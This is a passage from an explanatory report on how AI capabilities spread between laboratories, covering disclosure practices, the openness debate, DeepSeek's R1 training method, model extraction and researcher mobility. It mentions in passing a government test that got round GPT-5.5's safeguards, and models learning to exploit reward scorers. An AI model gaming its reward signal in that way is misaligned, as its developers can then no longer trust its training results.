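A 50% chance is the same as odds of 1, and an 80% chance is the same as odds of 4. Going from no industry authors to only industry authors multiplied the odds of releasing code by e^(−1.52), or about 0.22. All-academic teams released their code 81.4% of the time, which is odds of about 4.4. Multiplying that by 0.22 gives all-industry teams odds of just under 1, or a chance of about 49%, which is about 32 percentage points lower.

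That figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 94 papers. The reported standard error of 0.719 implies a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 62 points. The data end in 2021, and release became more common over the years studied. The study is therefore evidence of a difference between companies and universities, but it doesn't show that companies were publishing less over time.

The difference matters more as companies do more of the work. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic laboratories built about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. This shift could have reduced disclosure about large models even if no company had changed its publishing habits.

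The best recent measurements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. They score each company on 100 questions, such as whether it discloses the size of its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

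Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its questions and made several harder. It also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which share the lowest score, 14. But companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those approached agreed to prepare a report on their own practices, and in 2025 only 30% did.

Among companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, while IBM and Writer gained. Some scores fell because companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 that it used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025.

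Many of the index's questions concern matters of little use to a rival, such as water consumption and whistleblower protection. The part most relevant to the spread of ideas covers the model itself, including its size and architecture. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored no points on that part. Across the whole index, Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, and some things OpenAI did not.

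Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford's separate AI Index for 2026 also found the most advanced models to be the least transparent, with little disclosed about their training. This may not be independent confirmation, because earlier editions of the AI Index used the transparency scores.

### Who discloses what in late 2026

The seven laboratories below all publish something, but they differ in what they treat as safe to share.

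| Laboratory | Makes public | Keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety reports; a measure of its training progress | Size, architecture and weights of its main models |
| Anthropic | Much safety research | Weights; most work on making models more capable |
| Google | Papers, some after a delay; weights of its smaller models | Size and architecture of its Gemini models |
| Meta | Weights of its flagship, as of the 2025 index | Most details of its training data |
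| DeepSeek | Weights; detailed reports on design | Sources of its training data |
| Alibaba | Weights of more than 460 Qwen models | Weights of its flagship of November 2026 |
| Moonshot | Weights of Kimi K3 | Some offensive cyber abilities, which it reduced in Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Anthropic said in a 2023 statement of its views on safety that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It treats this secrecy as a safety measure, but it also protects the company's business.

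OpenAI became slightly more open in November 2026, when its chief scientist published figures from pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The figures are for log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token, which is L in the Chinchilla formula. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets in most frontier laboratories. It gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. If these use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent milestone.

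*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used 13 such values to calculate that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. Rivals can now see that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply, and roughly when, but they can't tell from these numbers which methods, data or chips were responsible. They also can't easily compare their own models with OpenAI's, because OpenAI measured the error on its own code and laboratories split text into tokens differently.

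Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that shared safety standards were worth it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for the disclosure and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic.

Access to the models themselves has narrowed. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers and that Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations. Both companies give security reasons, but restricting access also gives competitors fewer chances to study the models.

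Chinese laboratories still release more weights than American ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, written in September 2026, says DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot release capable open models every few months. Some also publish important methods. In 2025, for example, Moonshot described the weight-update rule it had used to train its Kimi K2 model without sudden jumps in error.

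Alibaba has become less consistent about releasing model weights. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that at the start of August 2026 the company disclosed that Qwen3.8-Max had 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to release the weights a week later. China's Ministry of Commerce then proposed to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and perhaps to restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. By November, Alibaba had presented a newer flagship without releasing its weights, according to *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson).

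The timing suggests that national security played a part, but Alibaba may also have wanted to sell access to its best model. One release is not enough to show a general retreat, and Z.AI still released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in August, after security reviews. Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, but China's planning ministry has linked it to compliance systems.

A laboratory can release a model's weights and still disclose little about how it trained the model. DeepSeek scored 32 on the 2025 transparency index and Alibaba 26, both below average. But DeepSeek's reports, such as the one on V3, are very informative about design, which the index gives limited weight. DeepSeek is therefore more useful to a rival looking for ideas than its score suggests.

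### Would more openness be better?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, because publishing an idea lets more people use it, and sooner. He worried about the period when laboratories are close to building very advanced AI. Publishing methods and code then would shrink the leader's advantage and might leave it no time for precautions. If a safety measure takes three months, a laboratory with a six-month lead can adopt it and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead cannot. Bostrom saw much less danger in openness about safety methods and goals.

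A lead improves safety, however, only if the leading laboratory uses it for that purpose. A company could instead use the extra months to build something more powerful, and secrecy would make this harder for outsiders to notice. The long period of secrecy since GPT-4 has not ended the race. Secrecy therefore needs to come with some commitment about how the laboratory will use its lead, though this doesn't show that publication is safe.

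*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which each team chooses how far to neglect safety in order to win. In the model, the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another's abilities. OpenAI's disclosure of its training progress could have this effect if the laboratories have not agreed on a limit. Pachocki's case for disclosure depends on such an agreement, which the laboratories could not check without shared measurements.

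Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a result helps people who want to misuse it more than those who want to prevent misuse. Publication does little for attackers who would have found the result anyway or who lack the skill to apply it. It most helps those who can use the idea but could not have discovered it. Defenders benefit only if a remedy exists and they can put it into use at a reasonable cost.

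Software flaws usually meet that last condition, because a company can write a fix in weeks and send it to every user, but many misuses of AI do not. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Detectors help only partly, because an attacker can discard the outputs they catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will often make misuse worse.

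They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

One argument against secrecy comes from computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a sound design can slow an attacker down. But hiding a flaw doesn't fix it, and when outsiders can't examine a system, fewer people are likely to find its faults and help repair them.

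This is a strong argument for openness about safeguards, such as the filters that stop a chatbot from helping with an attack. It is much weaker for training methods, because someone who learns a better one gains an ability that no later repair can take away. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that a centrifuge design for enriching uranium helps a country build bombs but doesn't help its neighbour build better shelters.

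The most practical complaint about secrecy is that outsiders can't check what companies claim. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics are well placed to examine large models because they don't depend on the companies that sell them, but that they need access to the models to do so. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 is an example of how secrecy limits outside checks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to find a general way round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

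Companies can reply that giving selected testers access allows scrutiny without publication. The institute found the flaw in GPT-5.5 without OpenAI releasing the weights or the training method. But such testers see only what the company lets them see, and in this case the institute could not adequately test the final safeguards.

Laboratories could also publish their safety research and keep the rest secret, which is roughly what Anthropic does and what Bostrom's analysis would favour. But many methods serve both safety and capability. Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in 2022 as a way to make a model less harmful with less human labelling. Two years later, DeepSeek cited the paper for a technique used to improve V3's answers to open-ended questions.

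## What rivals learn from a released model

Rivals can learn from a released model even if the company that made it keeps its methods secret. The release shows that the model's abilities are achievable, and customers can study how the model behaves, how fast it answers and what it costs. If the company also releases the weights, other engineers can examine the design directly, often with the help of a technical report. This is generally lawful because trade secret law allows reverse engineering, although a company's terms of service may forbid some uses.

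### Knowing that something works

Research is expensive partly because most ideas fail. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and a proper test of each costs $10 million. If it tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average, costing $55 million. If a competitor's product narrows the choice to two ideas, the average falls to 1.5 tests, or $15 million. The laboratory still has to do the work, but it can assign more people and chips to it with less fear of wasting them.

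Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea outsiders can easily notice. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI announced the first widely known one, o1, on 12 September 2024, but did not publish its method. Just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot both released comparable models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, and published how they trained them.

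### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), named large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought as the general approach. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training, and as it let the model write for longer before answering. A rival could conclude that both were worth paying for.

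On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. When OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1's score rose to 93%.

OpenAI also described what o1 did in its chains of thought, such as correcting mistakes and trying another approach when the first one failed, and published several complete examples. But customers saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the rest. Three of its researchers discussed the model's use of reinforcement learning in a talk OpenAI posted that October. The company did not disclose the exact algorithm, the training problems, the rules for scoring answers or the model's size.

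Earlier public work filled some of these gaps. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts that researchers had published in 2022. OpenAI had published a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, in 2017. DeepSeek had published its own method, group relative policy optimisation, which needs less computation, in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

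### Working out a design from outside

Rivals can also try to infer what a company has not disclosed. For example, a model's speed is a clue to its size, because the chips must read from memory every weight that the model uses for a token. Suppose a service generates 100 tokens a second for one customer, on machines that can read 4,000 gigabytes of memory a second. The machines can read at most 40 gigabytes per token, so if each weight is one byte, the model uses at most 40 billion weights per token.

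But outsiders rarely know how many chips a service uses, and twice as many chips would double this limit. The company may also have a small model draft text for the large one to check, which makes the large one seem smaller than it is. In a mixture-of-experts model, speed is a poor guide to the many weights the model doesn't use for a given token. Price is an even weaker clue, since the company may be making a large profit or selling at a loss.

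Outsiders have measured some features of released models exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used ordinary customer access to find the width of several OpenAI models. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. OpenAI confirmed their figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make such measurements harder. Width is a small part of a model's design, and knowing it doesn't help a rival work out how the company trained the model.

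Training methods are much harder to infer. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a paper by outside researchers, proposed reproducing o1 by combining reinforcement learning with a search through many possible solutions and frequent rewards along the way. This was a reasonable guess, especially as OpenAI had mentioned a learned scoring function. A month later, DeepSeek and Moonshot reported results close to o1's without tree search or rewards for individual steps.

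OpenAI has not published o1's method, so the researchers may still have been right about o1 itself. But they had correctly identified only the part OpenAI had already announced. A laboratory that followed the whole plan would have built expensive systems it did not need.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The first version came out in January 2025, and an expanded version, published after peer review that September, added many of the settings. The engineers began by making an experimental model, R1-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had been trained to predict text but not to answer questions.

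The engineers instructed the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer. Software checked whether the answer was correct and whether the text followed the required format, and gave the two checks equal weight. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with a known one. For programming, it ran the code on a set of tests. Nobody had to write worked solutions or judge the reasoning. The engineers also avoided using a second neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to earn high scores by exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

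For each question, the model wrote a group of 16 answers. The training software then calculated an "advantage" for each one:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, but only four are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

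Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive advantages and less likely to produce the others. If only one of the 16 answers were correct, its advantage would be about 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 were correct, or all wrong, no answer would beat the average and the model would learn nothing from that question. The training problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

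The software also limits how far each update can move the model. It compares the probability of an answer before and after the update, and stops rewarding an increase beyond a fixed ratio. It also applies a small penalty if the model drifts too far from an earlier copy.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. In each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its answers became much longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

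R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the engineers first trained the base model on several thousand readable examples. They then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers, which numbered about 800,000 according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). They added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. In the last stage they used neural networks to score helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit those networks.

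DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in some subjects and came close in others. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of eleven benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a mathematics exam. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 71.5%, below the 77.3% that OpenAI had reported for o1.

| What a rival would want to know | OpenAI on o1 | DeepSeek on R1 |
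|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Reinforcement learning, with no details | Full formula and most settings |
| How answers earned rewards | Not disclosed | Rules for each kind of task |
| Starting model | Not disclosed | DeepSeek-V3-Base, with public weights |
| Training problems | Not disclosed | Types and approximate numbers |
| Reasoning text | A few full examples, otherwise summaries | Visible in full |
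| Weights | Not released | Released |

Moonshot's method was similar to DeepSeek's. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) also compared each reward with the average for the same question, but they did not divide by the standard deviation. They cited OpenAI's 2024 work for the general direction. This is good evidence that the o1 announcement influenced their choice of research. Its influence on DeepSeek is harder to judge, because DeepSeek had already used its group method with rule-based rewards for mathematics.

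### What open weights and reports add

Open weights reveal a model's design more reliably than a closed model's behaviour does. The downloaded files show the number and size of the layers, how many experts the model has and how its attention mechanism works. Engineers can run the model, remove or change parts, and measure the effect. They can't read the training data or the learning rate from the weights, or tell which designs the developer tried and rejected, but a good technical report supplies some of this information.

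Moonshot based its next major model on a rival's open design, DeepSeek-V3. *Kimi K2*, a technical report from 2025, describes a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot kept DeepSeek-V3's general layout, including latent attention, but raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads. It could therefore use its experiments to improve a design that already worked. Moonshot in turn published the new design and the amount of training text, 15.5 trillion tokens.

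Rivals could also learn which mistakes to avoid from the R1 paper, as they could from the V3 report. Guo and colleagues compared their group method with PPO on a smaller model. PPO did much worse with one parameter at a common default of 0.95, but nearly as well when they changed it to 1.0. A laboratory that had tried only the default might have blamed the algorithm itself. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried tree search and a network for scoring individual reasoning steps, but had not made either work well enough to justify the resources it required.

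Other researchers used R1's recipe almost at once. Pan and colleagues released TinyZero, a small reproduction of R1-Zero, the same month R1 came out. For DeepScaleR, Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and reported that it surpassed o1-preview, the early version of o1, in mathematics. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), from Alibaba, cites both projects and extends reinforcement learning for reasoning to much longer documents.

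These projects show that the published method worked outside DeepSeek, but not that anyone could have rebuilt R1 at full size, because they had different starting points and tested different abilities. Small projects also often benefited from open models that larger companies had trained at great expense.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, alleged that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs (Fortune, 2025). Lewis Tunstall, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, could not rule this out, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the training recipe probably did not need those outputs.

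### Telling rediscovery from copying

When two laboratories announce the same advance within weeks of each other, one may have copied the other, or both may have read the same papers, bought similar chips and reached the obvious next experiment at about the same time. In 2024, for example, two groups working separately explained the error in OpenAI's scaling laws using public results.

Laboratories could often match a rival's result within months without stealing it. Suppose five laboratories are pursuing the same result, and each has a 10% chance of finding it in any month. After one succeeds, the chance that at least one of the other four will succeed independently within three months is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. If theft would have raised that chance to 90%, a match within three months would multiply the odds of theft by only 1.25. Timing is much stronger evidence of theft when few other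 laboratories were working on the problem, or when the result normally takes years to reproduce.

Release dates are also a poor guide to when a laboratory discovered something. R1 and k1.5 came out on the same day, as the blogger morluto points out, but the work behind them must have started much earlier. DeepSeek had already put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. A company can hold back a finished model or hurry one out when it hears that a competitor is about to launch.

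The development record is more informative, because a laboratory that found a method itself should have dated code, early experiments and some failures leading up to it. DeepSeek's paper from February 2024 is a public part of such a record. The R1 paper also credits individual engineers with particular steps, including the group method and the first demonstration that rewards for correct answers alone could produce long chains of thought. This is still the company's own account, but it would be harder to invent than a bare claim of originality.

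OpenAI was in the best position to compare R1 with o1, because it knew both methods. Mark Chen, one of its research leaders, wrote publicly in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so his statement is strong evidence that DeepSeek had found them, though he did not say which ideas he meant or vouch for the rest of R1.

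Investigators who suspect theft would look for details that two teams are unlikely to produce independently, such as the same programming mistake, unexplained constant or code comments. Similar general ideas are much weaker evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a safeguard in which a laboratory puts a different hidden mark in each person's copy of a sensitive document. If the document turns up at a competitor, the mark shows whose copy it was and when that person received it. Access logs and messages can then help show how it left the laboratory.

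Such evidence is most useful for showing that files were stolen. A thief who remembers an idea and writes new code for it leaves no copied text, and a laboratory with its own research record may still have used a stolen hint to choose its next experiment. Investigators can also mistake a laboratory's own work for theft. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI scientists were innovative and that policy should not assume their advances rest solely on theft. Toner (2026) also warned that American companies were vulnerable to intruders and insiders, so investigators who have direct evidence of a breach should not drop the case because the suspected laboratory has a public research record.

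## What researchers take with them when they change employer

A researcher who joins a competitor can tell her new colleagues things they could never work out from a released model. She was there when her old laboratory chose the design, and she remembers what else it tried. Much of this never appears in papers. DeepSeek's report on V3, for example, gives the final model's settings but doesn't describe the research that led to them.

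Knowing what failed can save a new employer a lot of money. In the earlier example of ten promising ideas, a laboratory that hires someone who saw nine of them fail needs one test instead of an average of 5.5. The new hire can say which nine failed in a sentence, without copying a file.

A researcher who changes employer will also remember rough settings, such as the range of learning rates that kept a large run stable. These are often good enough, because the new laboratory has to tune the method to its own data and machines anyway. She also brings her judgement, which is harder to put into words. When the error suddenly jumps in the middle of a long training run, somebody has to decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier copy of the model, and experience of previous runs presumably helps.

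The sociologist Harry Collins studied this kind of know-how in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new gas laser from Canada. The laboratories that succeeded had dealt with somebody who had already built one. Written sources alone weren't enough, and neither was advice from well-informed people who had not built one.

Software is easier to copy than a laser. Outside groups, for example, reproduced the basic training method of DeepSeek's R1 from its paper within weeks. Tacit knowledge probably matters most for work that small groups can't practise, such as training runs on tens of thousands of chips.

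A recruit can also bring mistaken conclusions. For example, a researcher whose team had tried the PPO algorithm only with the default setting that DeepSeek found to work poorly would arrive convinced that the algorithm doesn't work. Her knowledge also goes out of date, because she doesn't know what her old laboratory found after she left.

### Have staff moves become the main route?

In a footnote, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, claim that efficiency improvements "now primarily spread through employees switching companies". By efficiency they mean how much model performance a developer gets for each dollar it spends on training compute. They write this as

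p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

In the basic version of their model, everybody gets each improvement. Small developers can then reach old levels of performance more cheaply, while the biggest spenders use the same improvement to reach new ones. Publishing a paper has roughly this effect, but a new recruit brings improvements to only one company. If hiring replaced publication as the main route, laboratories that can afford experienced staff would pull further ahead of those that can't.

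Pilz and his co-authors make the claim about staff moves in a footnote, without data or a citation. Their only support for it is that leading developers had stopped publishing basic facts about their models, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The main text at the same point says instead that new algorithms spread "only through leaks or parallel innovation". The footnote is a reasonable guess about closed American laboratories in 2023, but it fits DeepSeek and Moonshot much less well, because they have published detailed methods since then.

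Staff moves could also have become more important without becoming more common. If a laboratory stops publishing and the same number of people leave each year, those people account for a larger share of the information that gets out.

### Who has moved

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, reported in May 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff after two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Zeki's later figures for DeepMind show a similar pattern.

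On these figures, Anthropic has had more chances to learn from its rivals' former staff than its rivals have had with former Anthropic staff. But the data don't distinguish an engineer who knew the whole training recipe from one who worked on billing.

The most expensive hiring contest began in June 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited for it from his competitors. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead the group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. According to an unconfirmed list of 44 members of the group, which circulated that July, about 40% were former OpenAI staff and 20% were former DeepMind staff.

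In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two founders of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI less than a year after their company launched. By June all eleven original co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

Some researchers leave to start rivals of their own.

| Company | Founded | Where the founders had worked |
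|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI |
| Mistral | 2023 | Google DeepMind and Meta |
| xAI | 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and others |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI, for two of the three |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mostly OpenAI |

Anthropic's founders included the researchers who led the work behind OpenAI's papers on scaling laws and GPT-3. Any company could read those papers, but the founders also knew how OpenAI had prepared the data and run the training. Anthropic released its first Claude model about two years after it started. It's impossible to say how much that experience sped up the release, because the founders were also unusually able and raised a great deal of money.

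Sometimes a company pays for the know-how as well as the people. In 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, from Character.AI, a start-up he had co-founded, and licensed the start-up's technology in a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion. The licence meant that Google did not have to worry about which of Shazeer's ideas belonged to Character.AI.

The evidence suggests that top researchers move between the United States and China less than the rivalry between the two countries might lead one to expect. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked at 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still did. The same year, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had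 never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States.

Neither study followed frontier laboratory staff specifically, and a few senior people may matter more than the averages. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in early 2025 and took charge of its basic AI research. Later that year, the OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu became chief AI scientist at Tencent, another large Chinese technology company.

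### Why Californian employers can't simply forbid it

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such agreements against employees since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Its Supreme Court confirmed in 2008 that even a limited restriction is void, and since 2024 a state law has applied the ban to agreements signed in other states. Companies also may not agree to avoid recruiting each other's staff. The US Department of Justice took action against six companies, including Apple and Google, over such agreements in 2010.

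Other places give employees less freedom to join a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on non-competes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

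A researcher who must wait a year before joining a new employer can still use her judgement there, but a trick that gives an advantage for only a few weeks will have lost most of its value by then.

### Does free movement help innovation?

The idea that people carry know-how with them when they change employer comes largely from AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994), which compared Silicon Valley with the technology companies along Route 128 near Boston. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often and exchanged know-how across company lines. The Boston companies were more self-contained, and by the late 1980s Silicon Valley had pulled ahead.

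In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson proposed that non-compete agreements caused the difference between Massachusetts and California. Both states protected trade secrets, but only Massachusetts enforced non-competes. He argued that each company would like to stop its own staff from joining competitors, even though all companies gain when know-how spreads between them. California's rule solved this problem by taking the choice away from them.

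Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this account in 2006 with monthly employment data. They found that computer workers changed employers unusually often both in Silicon Valley and elsewhere in California, which supports Gilson, since the same law applied throughout the state. But they found no such effect in other Californian industries, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

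Michigan provided a better test because it began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when a broader reform repealed an old ban. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors in Michigan and in states whose rules had not changed. They found in 2009 that the mobility of Michigan's inventors fell by about 8% relative to inventors in the other states, and by more for those with specialised skills. AI researchers have very specialised skills, so a non-compete would presumably restrict them more than most workers.

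In 2023, Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied whether restricting job moves affects invention by comparing states before and after changes in how strictly they enforced non-competes. They found that a typical increase in strictness reduced patenting by 16 to 19% over the following ten years.

The main argument against letting staff move freely is that a company will spend less on research if its staff can take the results to a competitor. Annamaria Conti found in 2014 that companies in states with stricter enforcement of non-compete agreements took on riskier research projects, as one would expect if this argument were right. The study by Johnson and his co-authors suggests that the benefits of movement are larger overall. But all this evidence comes from patents or from industries that patent a lot, and AI laboratories rarely patent their training methods.

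How much the new employer gains also depends on what it already knows. In a 2003 study, Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu looked at engineers who left American companies for foreign ones and checked whether the new employers' later patents built on the old employers' work. They found that hiring was most useful when the newcomer's expertise lay outside the employer's existing strengths. A laboratory that is weak in reinforcement learning may therefore gain more from hiring a specialist in that field than a leading laboratory would.

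### What an employer can still protect

Californian employers can still enforce confidentiality agreements and sue under trade secret law. Knowledge of failed experiments is hard to classify as either a trade secret or part of the general skill that a researcher may use anywhere. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state statutes, costly research showing that a process does not work can be a trade secret. But a researcher will remember which experiments failed, and it is very hard to prove that a competitor skipped an experiment because of what she told it.

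Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, some American courts allow an employer to argue that a former employee could not do a new job without using its secrets. In 1995 a federal appeals court relied on the doctrine to uphold an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker Oats for several months. California rejects the doctrine. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a post by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a Californian court did so in 2002 because the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. Another Californian court held in 2010 that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation.

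To win against the new employer, the old employer must therefore show that the new employer itself acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means, or got the employee to do so. The old employer usually has good records of what the employee downloaded, but it can't see what happens inside its competitor.

Courts accept indirect evidence of copying. WeRide, a maker of self-driving cars, sued AllRide, a rival that its former chief executive had started. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so quickly. AllRide had also put its radar on the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The expert said that WeRide's code would work only with the radar there. In 2019 the court granted WeRide a preliminary injunction.

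Similar evidence is harder to find for language models. Laboratories release new capabilities all the time, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of copying, and outsiders can't see the training code. Beck Reed Riden also argue that even the people who build these models don't fully understand how they work, which makes it hard to trace a stolen file to a particular ability. This seems a smaller obstacle, because a court could compare two companies' code or read the dated records of their experiments without having to explain how a model works. But a plaintiff gets access to those records only after it has alleged enough facts for the case to go ahead.

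Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and OpenAI made an allegation against Apple that October. Both claims concern products and hardware, so they have little bearing on how training methods spread.

### xAI v. OpenAI

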